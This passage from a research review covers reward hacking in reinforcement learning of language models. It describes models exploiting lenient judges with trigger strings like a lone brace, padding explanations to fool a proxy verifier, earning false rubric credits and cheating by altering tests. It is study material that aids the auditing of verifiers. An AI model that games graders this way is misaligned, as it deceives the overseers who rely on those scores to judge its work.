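In one of the two-pattern runs, with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, the model wrote a lone "{" in 2.5% of its responses and the judge accepted it 69% of the time, giving an exposure of 4.3. "Thought process:" had a higher acceptance rate, 86%, but appeared in only 0.7% of responses, so its exposure was 1.5. Use of the brace was the first to rise sharply, at step 40.

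Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, the starting step was about 280 divided by the exposure. By that estimate, exploitation of the brace would begin around step 62, with a 90% range of 33 to 117. In each of the six two-pattern runs, exploitation began within its predicted range but earlier than the central estimate.

These results explain the puzzle from Huang and colleagues' experiments. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting models against both checkers. The more accurate checker accepted "{" and "Thought process:" far more often, and the models exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. They exploited the original checker in only one of three runs, the one where a pattern's exposure exceeded 1.92. In the main runs, no pattern became sharply more frequent below that level.

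### What exposure leaves out

Exposure describes the model at the start of training and can fail to predict what happens later. In the run with the brace, "Thought process:" began to spread quickly ten steps after the brace did, and had replaced it by step 300. Similar replacements occurred in three of the six two-pattern runs. Once most responses contain the first exploit, the average acceptance rate in each group approaches that pattern's own rate, so only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can gain on it. Acceptance rate is therefore important for the next exploit, though it is a poor guide to the first, provided that the model still produces the rival pattern. In one run, the model had stopped producing the rival pattern, and the first exploit stayed in place.

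The failed prediction among the blocked runs has a similar explanation. The pattern with the highest exposure imitated a system message, and the judge accepted it 30% of the time. But the judge accepted 26% of all the starting model's responses, so using the pattern gave almost no advantage, and its share never rose.

Difficulty mattered for the same reason. All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. The vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of responses to hard problems and nearly two-thirds of responses to easy ones, so an accepted exploit on a hard problem received about 2.6 times the advantage of one on an easy problem. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, which may explain part of the difference.

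The largest uncertainty concerns patterns that nobody planted. If a pattern never appears in 4,000 samples, its exposure could still be as high as about 0.19. If the timing formula held at that level, which nobody has tested, the pattern could take off after about 1,500 steps, far beyond the 300 in these experiments. Such patterns sometimes appear without planting, as they did in the larger models trained by Huang and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues. An exposure audit can rank only the patterns that somebody has thought to list.

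Planting is at least a realistic way for a pattern to become common. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers fine-tuned six models on another model's solutions, 1.2% of which cheated by altering the tests. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Without the fine-tuning, two of eight models learned to cheat, but their true performance stopped improving rather than collapsing.

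### A task with an exact true reward

In most training studies, the "true" reward comes from another fallible judge. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a task small enough to compute every answer. In this task, a short program decides whether to allow or block an AI agent's action, based on ten features such as the tool, the user's authorisation level and the target domain. The model must explain a decision by naming the features responsible.

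There are 124,416 possible combinations of features, so a computer can find every minimal sufficient reason. This is a set of features that guarantees the decision whatever the values of the others, and that would no longer guarantee it if any feature were removed. An explanation's true score rises with the share of its cited features that belong to such a reason (precision) and with how much of one complete reason it covers (recall). The score falls if the explanation is too long or names the wrong decision.

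The researchers made several weakened versions of this exact verifier. One, the sufficiency proxy, checks only whether the cited features are enough to guarantee the decision. Adding irrelevant features can never lower its score, so an explanation that cites every feature gets the maximum score. Before any training, the researchers tested each verifier on pairs of explanations with different true scores and recorded how often it scored the worse one higher, counting ties as half. The rate for the sufficiency proxy was 20.8%.

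They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with each verifier as the reward. The model began with a true score of 0.731 on held-out cases. Where two final scores appear, they come from two runs.

| Verifier used as the reward | Preferred the worse explanation | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Treats some related features as the same | 3.0% | 0.844, 0.806 |
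| Checks recall but not precision | 13.2% | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 14.3% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Sufficiency proxy | 20.8% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only the decision | 50.4% | 0.714 |

In the first of two runs with the sufficiency proxy, the proxy gave the trained model 0.940 on the held-out cases, while the true score had fallen to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations. The average number of features it cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in this run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other, and one late explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. Training with the verifier that had no precision check also led to padding, and that verifier gave the final model 0.974 when its true score was 0.692.

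Padding was the error the researchers had expected, and their test set included padded explanations. Padding was also easy for the model to reach, since the model already cited five or six features on average when training began.

The table also shows why the preference test alone cannot predict the harm. The verifier that checked only the decision did worst on the test but caused less damage than the sufficiency proxy. The model nearly always named the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 steps its responses all received the same reward and it learned nothing. To allow for this, Arunkumar and colleagues multiplied the test result by the share of steps in which rewards differed, which a short trial run can measure. The product fitted the damage in their original experiments well, with a steeper slope for verifiers that scored explanations too high than for those that scored them too low.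 They fitted this relation after the runs had finished, so they tested it on a second set of experiments.

The direction of the damage replicated when the researchers rewrote the training code for different hardware and varied the model, its initial training and the numerical precision. In all ten new runs with the sufficiency proxy, the model ended with a lower true score than one trained on the exact reward, and in seven the difference exceeded two standard errors. Padding increased every time. Verifiers that scored too high again did more harm for a given test result than those that scored too low, although the size of this difference was very uncertain.

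The amount of damage did not replicate. It averaged 0.218 in the original experiments but ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones. The researchers tested several explanations, including the number of trainable parameters and numerical precision, but none accounted for the difference. They found that a weak starting model was less able to exploit the proxy. When they gave Phi-3.5-mini more initial training, which raised its starting score from 0.672 to 0.764, the damage rose from a negligible 0.017 to 0.087.

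Training with a language-model judge did no measurable harm. The model ended at 0.865, compared with an average of 0.871 for the exact reward. The researchers had suspected a problem because the judge looked too generous at the first training step, but a fuller test showed that it preferred the worse explanation only 9% of the time and scored slightly too low on average. The result comes from a single run in which the judge only identified which features an explanation cited, and an exact program did the rest. It is weak evidence about judges that must assess an argument themselves.

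### New credits from a weak judge

Rubrics give a judge a broader task. A rubric for a medical question might list facts to mention, a warning to include and a treatment to recommend, and the judge marks each criterion as met or not met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with two judges, a weak one (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Their reference standard was a panel of three models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

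The paper compares the judges' verdicts with the panel's majority verdict on responses from the untrained model. The weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria, while the strong judge wrongly credited 4.8% and 5.5% respectively. The paper calls these false-positive rates, but they are shares of all verdicts, and they would be higher as shares of only the criteria that the panel considered unmet.

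The researchers measured an exploitation rate every 25 training iterations. They took the criteria that the judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check, and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected, giving important criteria more weight. This is the share of accepted outputs that are false, limited to criteria for which the model has just begun to receive credit. Requiring all three members to reject a criterion makes the figure conservative, but mistakes that the panel members share go unnoticed.

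| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Part of the rise in wrong credits under the weak judge could occur even if the model has learned nothing about the judge, because as it meets the easier criteria, the remaining ones are harder to satisfy and more of the new credits will be mistakes. But the panel's overall scores levelled off while the weak judge's kept rising. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Each combination of judge and subject had only one run, but the rise in wrong medical credits was about the same when the researchers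 trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to classify 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit. In 36% of them, the response satisfied only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35%, the judge credited something that the response only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. These proportions stayed nearly constant throughout training and were similar for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many errors. An early audit could therefore have identified the types of error that training would exploit, but it would have given a poor idea of how common they would become.

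Some problems remained even with a better judge. When the panel compared medical responses using the rubrics, it preferred those from the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubrics it preferred the untrained model's responses on 78.4%. The trained model's responses were more complete, but also wordier and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something and less than 9% penalised faults, so a model could raise its score by adding material. An audit of false positives would not detect this, because the judge was applying the rubrics correctly.

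### Why the false positives on MBPP did not spread

Zhang studied a verifier whose many false positives did little damage. He trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP programming tasks for 400 steps, using either the original tests or a much larger set of extra tests as the reward, with five runs of each. The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward. On new tasks, scored with the extra tests, the two groups of models differed by 0.20 points, and the 95% upper limit on how much worse the models trained with the original tests did was 0.75 points.

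Zhang's audit of the untrained model's programs predicted well which tasks would produce false positives during training. Tasks were ranked by the share of passing programs that failed the extra tests, and the rankings from the audit and from training had a correlation of 0.80. On tasks the audit had flagged, 46% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2% on the others.

Overall, however, their share hardly changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. Zhang then trained two other small models, from DeepSeek and Llama, for 800 steps and again found no growth. The DeepSeek result is fairly strong, but the Llama experiment had about a 63% chance of missing a rise of four percentage points. Zhang also inspected the original model's false positives and found that only about half were real errors, but these did not become more common either.

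These errors earned far more rewards than most of the planted patterns did at first, so exposure alone does not explain why they weren't dangerous. The difference is whether rewarding an error once helps the model earn rewards on other problems. A lone "{" can be used on every problem, so rewarding it once makes it more likely everywhere, and each new use can earn another reward. A program that mishandles one MBPP task passes only that task's tests. On the task with the most confirmed errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so training had no repeated program to reinforce. Correct programs also earned the same reward as wrong ones, so the reward did not favour the errors.

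The separation was not complete. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so false positives received all the positive advantage. Training reinforced these wrong programs, but this did not make false positives more common on the same task or on others. When Zhang sampled the untrained models, their false positives already contained the same mistakes, about as often as after training.

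Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, provide more direct evidence that the scope of an error matters. They trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One artificial grader accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, with no pattern a model could learn. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35% to 36% of those to new questions. The model had memorised which wrong answers the grader accepted for each training question. By contrast, a preference for long answers spread to new questions in all eight runs, because an answer to any question can be long.

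Wrong rejections can also affect a model's answers to questions outside the training set. Llama-3.1-8B's training questions included 12 capitals of former states that it knew. When the grader accepted all 12 answers, the model later declined to answer 5% of the questions about 187 other such capitals that it also knew. When the grader rejected all 12, with its other verdicts unchanged, the model declined to answer 90% of them.

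The memorised answers show that a model can learn to exploit even a local error on the tasks used for training, which did not happen in Zhang's experiments. The difference is probably because a model can repeat a one-word answer exactly but seldom writes the same program twice. Zhang's training may also have been too limited to reveal the effect, since it raised accuracy on new MBPP tasks by less than three percentage points. A larger model might find a trick that works across many tasks, such as returning whatever value the tests expect, which could make the tests' weaknesses far more harmful.

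### Do static audits understate the risk?

Gupta and Joshi conclude in their survey that the kind of error a verifier makes affects training more than the error rate does. Random errors usually only delay learning. In one experiment they cite, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the model still reached 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% with correct rewards. Errors that a model can learn to trigger can stop progress or cause a collapse, even when they are rare at first.

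The studies above support this, but the distinction can become circular if researchers call an error exploitable only after a model has exploited it. Gupta and Joshi's definition requires the model to produce the trigger "often enough", without saying how often that is. Lyu and colleagues make this measurable, with a threshold of about two rewards per step in their set-up. The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, and several central results are each based on a single run.

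Gupta and Joshi suspect that static audits, which test a verifier on a fixed set of outputs, understate how often a model will produce exploitable false positives. They add that nobody has measured this directly in reinforcement learning. A direct test would measure the false-positive rate on the model's outputs before and during training, using the same reference standard.

Zhang's experiment comes close to testing this. In the audit before training, 15.3% of passing programs failed the extra tests, almost the same share as during training, so the audit did not understate the overall false positive rate. But programs written during training revealed false positives on 74 tasks where the audit had found none, because the audit had included too few passing programs for each.

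In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, the audit of the starting model underestimated how often the successful patterns would earn rewards. The judges accepted the patterns at close to the audited rates in the first ten steps, but the model produced the successful ones more and more often. By the time exploitation became visible, these patterns had been earning rewards at 1.2 to 2.6 times the predicted rate in the main runs, and 2.1 to 3.4 times in the runs with two planted patterns.

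A verifier's overall false-positive rate can change greatly when the model's outputs change, even if the verifier stays the same. Suppose 3% of a model's wrong responses are a single brace, which the verifier accepts 69% of the time, and the verifier accepts 1% of all other wrong responses. The false-positive rate is 3%. If training raises the brace's share of wrong responses to 90%, the rate rises to 62%.

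The other two studies fill less of the gap. Mahmoud and colleagues tracked the wrong credits through training, but their earlier audit used different questions, required a majority vote instead of unanimity, and covered all verdicts instead of new credits, so we cannot tell from the two figures how much the audit understated the problem. Arunkumar and colleagues knew the true score of every response, but their main verifiers gave graded scores with no acceptance threshold, so there was no false-positive rate to compare. None of the four studies made the full comparison for an unplanted weakness that a model had discovered and exploited.

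Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting false-positive and false-negative rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. They also ask for a trusted reward alongside the training reward, deliberate attacks on any model-based verifier, results from several runs, and the best checkpoint as well as the last.

Measuring only at the start and end could still miss an exploit that was later replaced by another, as the lone brace was. Checking outputs at regular intervals, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, would reveal the sequence. They also propose a signal for deciding when to stop that needs no outside judge. It compares how likely the model is to write a given response with and without the rubric in its prompt. In their four main runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the weak judges' own scores did not indicate when to stop. The signal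 can show that real progress has stopped, but someone must still read the outputs to find out which error the model is exploiting.
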